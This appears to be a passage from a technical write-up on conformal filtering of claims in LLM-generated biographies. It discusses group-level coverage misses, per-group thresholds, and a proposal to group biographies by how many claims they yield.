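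Conformal filtering had a similar problem. It met its targets almost exactly over all biographies, but in some settings it missed them by as much as 10 points on average across groups. Methods that adjust the threshold for each group reduced these misses, though by less than they reduced calibration errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes related work by Cherian and colleagues on guarantees for different groups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold for any confidence score but don't determine how many claims are kept.

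A natural extension would be to group biographies by the number of claims they yield. Biographies that yield 50 claims have more chances of error than those that yield ten, so one threshold may be too lenient for long lists and too strict for short ones. One of Liu and Wu's methods predicts a threshold from all the claim scores in a biography, but it first stretches or squeezes every list to 25 numbers, which discards the claim count. Grouping by count would show whether the guarantee holds for both long and short lists.
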